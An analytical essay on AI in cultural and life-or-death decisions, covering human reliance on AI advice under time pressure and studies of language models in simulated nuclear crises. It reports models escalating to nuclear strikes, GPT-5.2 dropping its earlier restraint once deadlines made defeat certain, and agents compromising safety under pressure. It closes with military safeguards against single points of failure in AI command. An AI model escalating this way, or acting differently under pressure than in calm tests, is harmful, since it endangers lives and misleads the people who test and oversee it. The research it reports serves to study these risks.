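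Whether to return an object depends on both facts and justice. The Council of Europe wants states to use AI to protect heritage and to provide evidence of illegal practices. Software could match a mask in a museum with a photograph taken before soldiers looted a village, which would help the village prove its claim. But better image matching would not settle whether the museum should return a mask that a hungry family sold for a few coins.

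For minorities, it also matters which people decide. A qualified official in the capital could leave a minority's shrine off the register and still satisfy the charter's rule. In *The Risks of "Cultural Invisibility" in the Age of AI*, Andrea Crismani (2025) defends "cultural dignity", the right of people and communities to keep control over how others represent and interpret them. He reports that UNESCO's expert group wants affected communities to have a say in the design, training and use of AI models that draw on their culture. This would give them influence over the tools, but they would still need a place in the procedure for registering the shrine.

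### Is culture too vague for a ban?

A law that barred AI from "cultural decisions" would be unworkable. Spell-checkers influence how people write, and a music program at a wedding influences which songs guests remember. *The Benevento Charter* states that it is hard to give a complete and indisputable description of culture. Crismani notes that UNESCO's 2025 report on cultural policies offers no closed definition either, and describes culture as "a system of meaning, belonging, creativity and care", which could cover almost anything people do together.

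Supporters of a prohibition can avoid the word "cultural" by naming specific decisions, such as the issuing of a fatwa, a synod's vote on a creed, an entry in the national heritage register or a school board's adoption of a curriculum. Each has a known office or procedure and takes effect at a set moment, so anyone can check who made it. This reply seems right, and it makes a hard prohibition about as clear for these decisions as California's rule is for insurers.

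But it protects only communities that have such procedures. The speakers of a dialect may have no academy, and a faith without clergy may have nobody to name. A list of offices also favours the people who currently hold them over members of the same community who want change, and it omits influences that don't pass through any office.

### A feed that never decides anything

An AI recommendation feed chooses which songs, films or posts to show each user. No single choice settles anything for a community, but repeated choices can change its culture. Suppose songs in a minority language make up 10% of what people play, and the feed reduces that share by a tenth every year. After ten years it is about 3.5%. Nobody would have decided that the language should be played less, and its speakers would have had no meeting at which to object.

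Crismani worries that AI systems could gain "de facto authority" over how cultures appear through their scale and speed. He also describes model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose variety. UNESCO's expert group warns that this could further marginalize small languages and cultures. These arguments are mostly theoretical, and AI could have the opposite effect in some places. The Council of Europe expects AI translation to help people find works in languages they cannot read, which could bring more readers to novelists who write in small languages.

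Even if Crismani is right, a hard prohibition would be the wrong response. No company could have a person approve billions of recommendations, and having a minister choose everyone's songs would be worse than leaving the choice to the feed. Crismani suggests diversity audits and exposure quotas, while the Council of Europe suggests competition law. Alexandra Xanthaki (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, her report as UN Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, wants states to urgently set limits on companies that use AI for profit. People can set such limits for the whole feed without choosing each item it shows.

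### An AI that drafts the curriculum

Suppose an education ministry asks an AI system to draft a history course of 60 lessons. A board of teachers and elected members must approve it, so the draft is decision support. The system produces 400 pages overnight. The board spends a day on them, changes three lessons and approves the rest. If the draft leaves out a famine, the board is less likely to notice than if a lesson had covered it badly.

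No emergency forced the board to work this way. Writing the course would have taken months, and the draft was free and looked finished. Members had real power to reject the draft, but they would then have had to write the course themselves.

The board would do better to choose the 60 topics before it sees any draft. The system could then write lesson plans, suggest sources and point out gaps. Al-Sharif similarly advises muftis that AI must serve their legal reasoning, not generate it. The board would lose some of the time that software saves, perhaps a few weeks, but it would itself decide what children learn about their country's past. It could also disclose which parts the system wrote, much as *The Benevento Charter* calls on heritage officials to do.

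### Which crates to carry out of the flood

Rescuers at a flooded museum have limited time to decide what to save. At a November 2025 conference organised by ICCROM, an intergovernmental body for conservation, deputy minister Anastasia Bondar argued that AI should extend human capacity when urgent decisions determine which heritage survives. She also said that local knowledge and the skills of people on site are irreplaceable.

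Suppose a museum keeps 500 crates in its basement, and floodwater will reach them in 40 minutes. Four people can each carry out one crate every two minutes, so together they can save 80. For every minute they all spend discussing what to take, they save two fewer crates.

| How the team chooses | Crates saved | Who decided what matters most |
|---|---|---|
| It discusses the choice for ten minutes | 60 | The team |
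| Software ranks the crates at once | 80 | Whoever designed the ranking |
| It follows a list written before the flood | 80 | The museum and the communities it consulted |

The software saves 20 more crates than the discussion does, but they may be the wrong ones. A program trained on auction prices might rank a plain wooden bowl near the bottom, although a village uses it every year to bless the harvest. The software could account for this only if somebody had recorded the bowl's importance, and a museum with such records could have written the list from them.

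If the museum and the communities rank the crates in advance, the team can act quickly on a human decision about value. Software could still help by tracking the water and deciding the route to the highest-ranked crates that people can safely reach.

If there is no list, requiring people to choose on the spot would cause some objects to be lost. The team might reasonably follow the software for the 80 crates, especially if nobody present knows the collection. Anyone who does know it should be able to send a carrier back for the bowl, which would mean losing one other crate.

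## What time pressure does to people who use AI advice

Experiments give some support to the assumption that people in a hurry do what a computer suggests, but the effect of a deadline is often modest and depends heavily on how good the advice is and when it arrives. Dr Amin, with thirty seconds to act on a recommendation, seems likely to press "yes", as the museum team racing the flood seems likely to follow the software's ranking. Much of the argument about human approval rests on the same assumption, including the argument over officers who may have approved Lavender's names in seconds.

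### Measuring reliance

Researchers often measure reliance by asking a person for an estimate, showing her some advice and then asking her again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI system's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight she gives the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had adopted 60%. If the advice had made her suspicious and she had moved to 30%, the weight would have been −0.5.

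The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero, and a few extreme values can distort an average. Some researchers therefore use a normalised version, which always lies between 0 and 1:

normalised reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This also gives 0.5 for the pathologist who moves from 40 to 50, but it ignores the direction of her move. If she moves to 30, away from the advice, it gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if she had partly followed it.

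How far someone moves towards advice doesn't show whether they were right to move. If two equally good judges form independent estimates, it usually makes sense to average them, which means moving halfway towards the other's estimate, a weight of 0.5. The best weight is lower for a system that is usually wrong and higher for one that is nearly always right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers instead count how often people switch to the system's answer and how often the switch is a mistake.

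### Pathologists with ten seconds

Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample because some genetic tests are unreliable when that share is too low. Rosbach and colleagues gave this task to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then judged them again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in both sessions. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

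| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Normalised reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A judgement counted as correct if it rightly put the share of tumour cells above or below 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The countdown did not make this more frequent, with 19 cases under it and 19 without it. The errors were larger under the countdown, but with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, the difference could easily be chance.

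The rise in reliance is less likely to be due to chance, but it is small. If an expert's first estimate was 40 and the AI's was 60, a rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 would move the final answer from 49.6 to 50.8. That difference would rarely matter unless the estimate was already close to a threshold.

Ordinary inconsistency may also have contributed to the rise. An expert who made a hurried first guess might well give a different answer two weeks later even without advice, and normalised reliance counts movement in either direction. No group judged the images twice without AI, so the experiment cannot separate reliance from inconsistency. Inconsistency could also explain some of the 38 overturned judgements.

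The results also support the view that machines protect decisions from haste. With AI and a countdown, the experts' average error was 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone with no time limit. The AI session always came second, so familiarity with the images may explain part of the improvement. But at the 25% threshold, 38 correct judgements became wrong after bad advice, and only 29 wrong ones became right after good advice. A system can therefore reduce the average error and still lead to more wrong decisions when the decision depends on a cut-off.

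### Why earlier experiments disagree

Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier studies of time pressure had conflicting results. In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), people depended more on automation when time was short, but Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that people relied on it less in time-critical situations.

Some of the disagreement is about whether reliance helps, which depends on the quality of the advice. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone mission. Time pressure made them depend more on the automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

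How tight the deadline is may matter too. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, say the experiments by Rice's group involved "extreme time pressure". In their own test, 45 novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with five or ten seconds per bag. An aid that was right 85% of the time did not improve the novices' performance, apparently because it was no better than they were. People who still have time to search the image themselves have little reason to defer to such an aid.

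People can rely too little on a better aid, even in a hurry. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people looked at pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look.

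Part of that increase arose because hurried participants disagreed with the system more often, which gave them more chances to switch. Their first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds, compared with 68% after ten. With the system's help, accuracy rose to 78% and 80% respectively, but copying the system every time would have given 92.3%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the system was right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements, but participants switched to its answer in fewer than half.

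Hua and colleagues expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors but found no clear increase. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. The time limit also applied only to looking at the faces, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer.

Whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after giving their own answer may explain more of the conflict. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while others gave their own answer first. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure over-relied on the AI more often when its recommendation came first.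 People without time pressure showed no such difference. Dr Amin faces both unfavourable conditions, because she sees the recommendation before she has formed a view and has only thirty seconds.

In an earlier experiment, the same team gave 159 participants alternating five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same way after the timer was removed. If this also happens in hospitals and headquarters, time pressure could affect decisions made after it has eased. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance on AI depending on the type of task and when the pressure began.

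People can also use a system more often without letting it do more of the thinking. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, participants matched missiles to missions. They used the automation more often when time was short, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

These results are compatible if a short deadline makes people rely on advice that is already in front of them and easy to follow, but ignore advice that takes time to read. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

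### West Point cadets and the public

Training might make people better at telling good advice from bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features, such as tail shape. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which could be wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

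Every round that counted had a time limit of ten or seven seconds. Because nobody did the main test without a limit, the study compares two groups under time pressure and cannot show how that pressure affected either group.

Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the trials counted, compared with 9.0% for the public. The trials counted include those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. Cadets switched more often when their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

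The study found no such advantage in accepting good advice. By its count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures may be too high. The paper says it counted only easy rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its 516 cadet trials roughly equal the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). Some participants counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore have already given the right answer and kept it.

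It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from military training. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between.

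Among the pathologists, each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a 0.06 drop in normalised reliance, the same size as the increase under the countdown. Relying less on the system helps when it is wrong, but an experienced doctor who ignores good advice also harms patients.

### Starting with a chatbot

Many decisions take longer than ten seconds but still have a deadline. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 Americans to imagine they sat on a city council. A company that had polluted the water supply was offering to help pay for the clean-up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

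Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could consult a chatbot, which had access to all the documents, only during the first third of that time, some only during the last third, some throughout, and some never. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for faults such as invented facts.

| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
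|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Among people given ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start clearly did better than those who got it near the end. Of those who got it late, 38% could not use it effectively. This fits the idea that people in a hurry cannot benefit from advice that takes time to absorb. The early users also scored higher than people with no chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance.

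With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people who began on their own scored higher. Zhi and colleagues emphasise this reversal, although none of the differences in essay scores among the 30-minute groups was individually statistically significant. The evidence on the value of extra time is stronger. Twenty more minutes added about three points for people without a chatbot but less than one for people who had it only at the start. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

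These results suggest that allowing more time for hurried decisions may achieve little if officials begin with an AI summary and then stop looking for other information. If the education board chose its 60 history topics before seeing a draft, it would probably make better use of an extra week than if it started with the draft.

The essay score rises with the number of arguments, so it doesn't show who made the wiser decision. Another language model did most of the grading, though one of the researchers checked 100 participants' essays and mostly agreed with its grades. The chatbot used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available in late 2026. A stronger model might help people with little time even more, or give them even less reason to read the documents.

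### Saying "I don't know"

An officer who cannot tell whether a building is a school should be able to say so and ask for another photograph. AI advice may make people less willing to admit such doubts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so people had little to gain from following its advice.

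In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When later experiments added money, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results from the 843 people in one of these experiments. Those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payments with every question.

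| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The prospect of losing money made people with AI more careful. They consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and got more answers right. But they still gave more than twice as many wrong answers as people without AI. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as Dr Amin's recommendation would, and with no money at stake, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

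Confidence also rose when it should have fallen. Where the researchers asked about it, people with neither AI nor money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, while those with AI averaged 76. A supervisor who used an officer's confidence to decide which approvals to check again would miss many of these errors.

None of the five experiments had a deadline. Marcoccia and colleagues cite related work by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, and neither payments nor time pressure eliminated the effect. It is also unclear how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right, as a hospital system ought to be. Following such a system would often be sensible, but in the rare case where it was wrong, a person's doubt might be the only warning.

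### Fear, and two mistakes in war

None of these studies put anyone in danger. The pathologists watched a countdown, but no patient was waiting for their answer. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for taking part, and a wrong answer about a film cost ten cents. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how a frightened person uses advice when a mistake could kill hundreds of people. High stakes might make people more careful, as small payments did. Fear might also narrow their attention, as in the tunnel vision the paramedics describe on bad calls. Two military disasters show that people under real threat can make either error.

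On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook it for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. They had rejected the combat system's correct output "under extreme stress", according to *What is Human in Judgment?*.

"Rejected" may suggest a more deliberate choice than the crew made. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Some may have misread the correct information or never taken it in, so algorithm aversion is only one possible explanation.

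During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew believed it was heading for them. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

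The crews treated their computers differently, but in each case they acted on the more frightening interpretation. The Vincennes crew did not act on information that the aircraft was harmless, and the Patriot crews accepted a warning that an aircraft was a missile. Perhaps fear mainly makes people believe in the threat, whatever the computer shows. Stanislav Petrov is a counterexample because he doubted an alarming report, though he did not have to decide whether to fire. Two well-known disasters cannot settle the question, because crews who judged correctly under the same strain get far less attention.

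Telling crews to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado. More time might have helped the Patriot crew, because the British investigators thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

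## How AI models decide under deadlines

A deadline might change what an AI model decides, as it can for a person. If so, tests in calm conditions would not reliably show how the model behaves in a crisis, and a government that relied on them could give authority to a system it did not understand. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulated wars.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against itself. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army.

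On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each option by its level of force, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the scores. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, a single tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and full-scale nuclear war 1,000.

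The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average force without a deadline | Average force with a deadline |
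|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Claude lost more often under deadlines, mainly because GPT-5.2's behavior changed. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one, but its own average level of force hardly changed. Gemini's average barely moved either, so the tournament shows clear signs of a deadline effect only in GPT-5.2.

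GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Across the tournament, at least one side reached that level in 95% of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, while *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a press release from his university, King's College London, describes it as threats. The 95% may include both, because two of the options that score above the threshold of 450 are threats to destroy cities, so a model could pass it without firing anything.

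Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the program replaced an already extreme choice with a more forceful one. The program sometimes did this to nuclear-level choices to simulate technical failures and misunderstandings.

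Even when losing, no model ever chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. A losing model might use less force for a while.

### The nineteenth turn

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the deadline was part of the reasoning. The scenario had a 20-turn limit and included warnings that the opponent wanted to overthrow the government, that defeat could mean execution for the leaders, and that "all options must be considered".

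On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it did so. On turn 18, it threatened Gemini's forces with nuclear weapons but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini took the threat for a bluff and forecast that the next move would be an all-out conventional effort.

On turn 19, GPT-5.2 first considered how much time was left. It was behind on territory, "the only victory metric", and reasoned that this move had to "set conditions for Turn 20". It chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and limited to military targets. The accident rule then turned the strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and GPT-5.2 won.

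Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. But on the final turn GPT-5.2 announced the strikes it chose, so the surprise can be explained without deception. Gemini had wrongly inferred from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would stay restrained. A safety tester who watched only the open-ended games would probably have made the same mistake.

The models could sometimes describe a possible bias in their own judgement, but a model that does this may still act on the bias. In a game with the same scenario and opponent, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and the threat to its survival could push its assessments towards the worst case. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened to destroy the enemy's cities on the same turn.

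### How much the deadline explains

Each model played only twelve games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its games against the other models, all six would have been in games with a deadline about 3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the games were not really independent because they shared a few opponents and scenarios.

A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. The open-ended scenarios were about allies' confidence and the rise of a rival power. The deadline scenarios included the plot to overthrow the government and a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, which contained the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have responded to those words as much as to the turn limit. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two. He mentions, but only in passing, early rounds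 in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the program did not enforce a deadline, which supports his interpretation. A better test would run every scenario many times, with and without a deadline.

The scoring also pushed the models towards force. A concession could only lose territory, and nothing in the rules rewarded peace. A full nuclear attack could win the game if the other side did not launch one on the same turn, whereas a real president who destroyed an enemy's capital could still face retaliation from its submarines. The models' refusal to concede may therefore show mostly that they understood the rules.

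### Fewer moves or less time

Payne's deadlines reduced the number of moves a model had left without limiting its time to think. A hospital system that must answer Dr Amin within thirty seconds has limited thinking time instead. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which models under time pressure stopped reasoning and gave wrong answers, and a test called Gaia2 in which models set to think harder did worse on time-sensitive tasks. A hospital that measured a system's accuracy without a time limit could therefore overestimate how well it would perform at night, when it might cut its reasoning short or answer after the transfer team has left.

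Models may also respond more to urgent wording than to the time left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested models that negotiated with each other against a clock. One group learned the total time only at the start. At every turn, a second group saw the seconds remaining, and a third saw only a reminder that the deadline was near and they should hurry. The reminder led to the most deals, even though it didn't include the time left, and the single announcement led to the fewest. The same model also reached agreement when the limit was set in turns, as in Payne's games.

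If hospital or military systems behave like this, an operator who types "hurry" could change a recommendation without giving the system any new facts. Pressure led to agreement in the negotiations and to nuclear strikes in Payne's games. Urgency may push a model towards whatever counts as success in the task, but two such different experiments cannot establish that.

Testers who rely only on urgent wording could miss another kind of pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure that someone writes into a prompt from pressure that builds up during a task, as following the rules takes more time or effort or becomes impossible. GPT-5.2 was under both kinds, because the scenario was alarming from the start and the model's position got worse as the turns ran out. A single-question test can reproduce the alarm but not the gradual loss of alternatives.

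### Older and newer simulations

Two studies from 2024 raised similar worries about models that are now long out of date. In one, Rivera and colleagues let models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes in sudden, unpredictable jumps, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 later models and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

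Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, which Payne's tournament did not do. They gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. In Payne's summary, the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) later summarised the result more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, saying only that the models' responses can be more aggressive.

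Jensen and colleagues also ran the largest of these tests, on newer models as well as GPT-5.2. Eight models acted as advisers in 151 scenarios, about half of which were crises where a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in roughly 8% to 22%. Each model recommended no escalation in between a third and a little over half of its answers.

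In tests by Jensen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than two of every 1,000 games lasting 15 turns would include a nuclear strike, yet GPT-5.2 chose such strikes at least twice in its eight games with deadlines in Payne's study. Something in Payne's design must explain the difference, and it could be the deadline, the opponent that fought back or the territory to be won. Jensen and colleagues tested none of these.

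They tested alarming language by adding two sentences to some versions, one saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 17.0% of its answers, up from 12.8%. Two other models showed a clear rise and five did not. GPT-5.2's increase was modest compared with the change in Payne's tournament, which suggests that alarming language alone does not explain its behaviour there.

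When the researchers asked a model each crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who wanted a particular recommendation could keep asking until the model gave it. A leader who has to use such advice should at least see all five answers, though with ten minutes until a missile lands, there may be no time to ask why they differ.

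### Judgement or role-play

Payne's tournament provides a specific argument against giving such models strategic authority. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models in open-ended games, but its restraint did not carry over to games with a deadline once it meant certain defeat. Nobody can test a model in every crisis it might face, so a change like this could first appear in a real one. If the model only gives advice, a person may notice that its behaviour has changed, but a model with authority could order a launch before anyone notices.

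Critics reply that the tournament measured role-play, in which the models continued a Cold War thriller because the prompt asked for one. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, on the blog skyresearch, objects that Payne used no human players and did not test whether the results depended on his prompts. Commenters in nick238's Hacker News thread *Shall we play a game?* point out that people routinely use nuclear weapons in computer games and might well have done the same in Payne's. One quotes a line, apparently from the game's code, telling the models that nuclear options could be "important strategic tools".

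This is a good objection to treating the tournament as a forecast of what a model would do in a real war, but it does not support giving models authority. If a model's choices in a simulation are weak evidence of its judgement, then the low rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found is no reason to trust it either, and there is hardly any other evidence of how models would handle a nuclear war. A real headquarters would also have to describe the crisis to the model in text, which the model might mistake for another game.

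None of these studies shows that people would do better under a deadline. A leader who is about to lose a war, and perhaps be executed, might also use nuclear weapons. Software has an advantage over a president because testers can replay the nineteenth turn thousands of times with different wording and correct the problems they find. But this is of little use until someone runs those tests on the exact system a government intends to use.

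*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes a different use for models, exploring in advance how a crisis could run out of control. Payne also sees his tournament as a tool of this kind. Using models this way would leave decisions with people and give them time to think about the results. But critics who dismiss the tournament as role-play have the same reason to distrust these explorations, unless researchers first compare the models' choices with those of human players in the same game.

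## Building the limit into the system

Engineers can limit what a model is able to do in any crisis, even though nobody can test it in every one. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) takes nuclear weapons as the precedent and sorts the available safeguards by purpose. Integrity of command means a force acts only on genuine orders. Containment means the failure of one part causes only a partial catastrophe. Soundness of command means someone or something checks the orders from the top.

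Armies already have some protection against bad orders because people carry them out. A pilot can question an order, delay, or refuse if it is plainly unlawful. Torges argues that this protection disappears as machines that always obey replace those people. The US Air Force, for example, is developing drones that fly as "loyal wingmen" directed by one crewed aircraft, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated. If a lead drone then directs a swarm, the nearest person is one level further up the chain of command. In the extreme case, a single person commands a fully automated force, and a hacker, a plotter or a faulty system that took over that position would control the whole force.

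### Making sure that an order is genuine

The simplest safeguard is to keep the AI's output disconnected from the means of acting on it. A hospital could show recommendations on a screen and accept transfer bookings only from a separate terminal that staff use. As long as the separation is complete, the system can't move a patient or launch a missile, however capable or mistaken it is. Complete separation is hard to maintain in a large network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the US system for nuclear warning and command has more than 200 parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Separation also doesn't stop people from believing a wrong answer and acting on it. Herbert Lin's fully automated chain ends in a confident recommendation to a national leader, who could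 act on it even if the AI had no connection to any missile.

Some systems need a connection because they do the work after a person approves it. Designers can require a human credential, such as a code or a card, for every act these systems take. If one credential unlocks the system for a whole night shift, the AI has authority until morning. Requiring a credential each time ties each act to a named person and leaves a record, but it cannot show that the person understood the decision, because Dr Amin's card works the same after thirty seconds' thought as after an hour's.

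Nuclear forces add two-person authorisation and coded locks. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, an online guide, outlines the American arrangement. The president proves her identity with a card that officials call the "biscuit", a command centre sends out an encrypted order, and two people must act together in the missile control centre, submarine or bomber. This protects against one crew member who is disloyal or confused. Electronic locks on the weapons add a physical barrier against a whole crew, or a thief, without a valid code. A state that wanted a hard prohibition would also have to require that both people be human, because otherwise an armed force short of staff could count a program as the second.

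The president has no such partner. According to the guide, US law doesn't require anyone else to agree to the president's order, and Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, finds that nearly every nuclear-armed state gives this authority to its head of state alone. These procedures can therefore confirm that an order is real, but one person judges whether it is wise.

### Limiting the damage

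A system that commands less force can do less harm. Suppose one AI controller directs 1,000 armed drones and has a 1% chance each year of failing badly. If ten controllers direct 100 drones each, with the same chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 10%. The average number of drones under a failed controller stays at ten a year, but the chance of losing control of all 1,000 at once becomes tiny. Splitting control this way is worthwhile if people could survive the failure of one controller but not of all ten.

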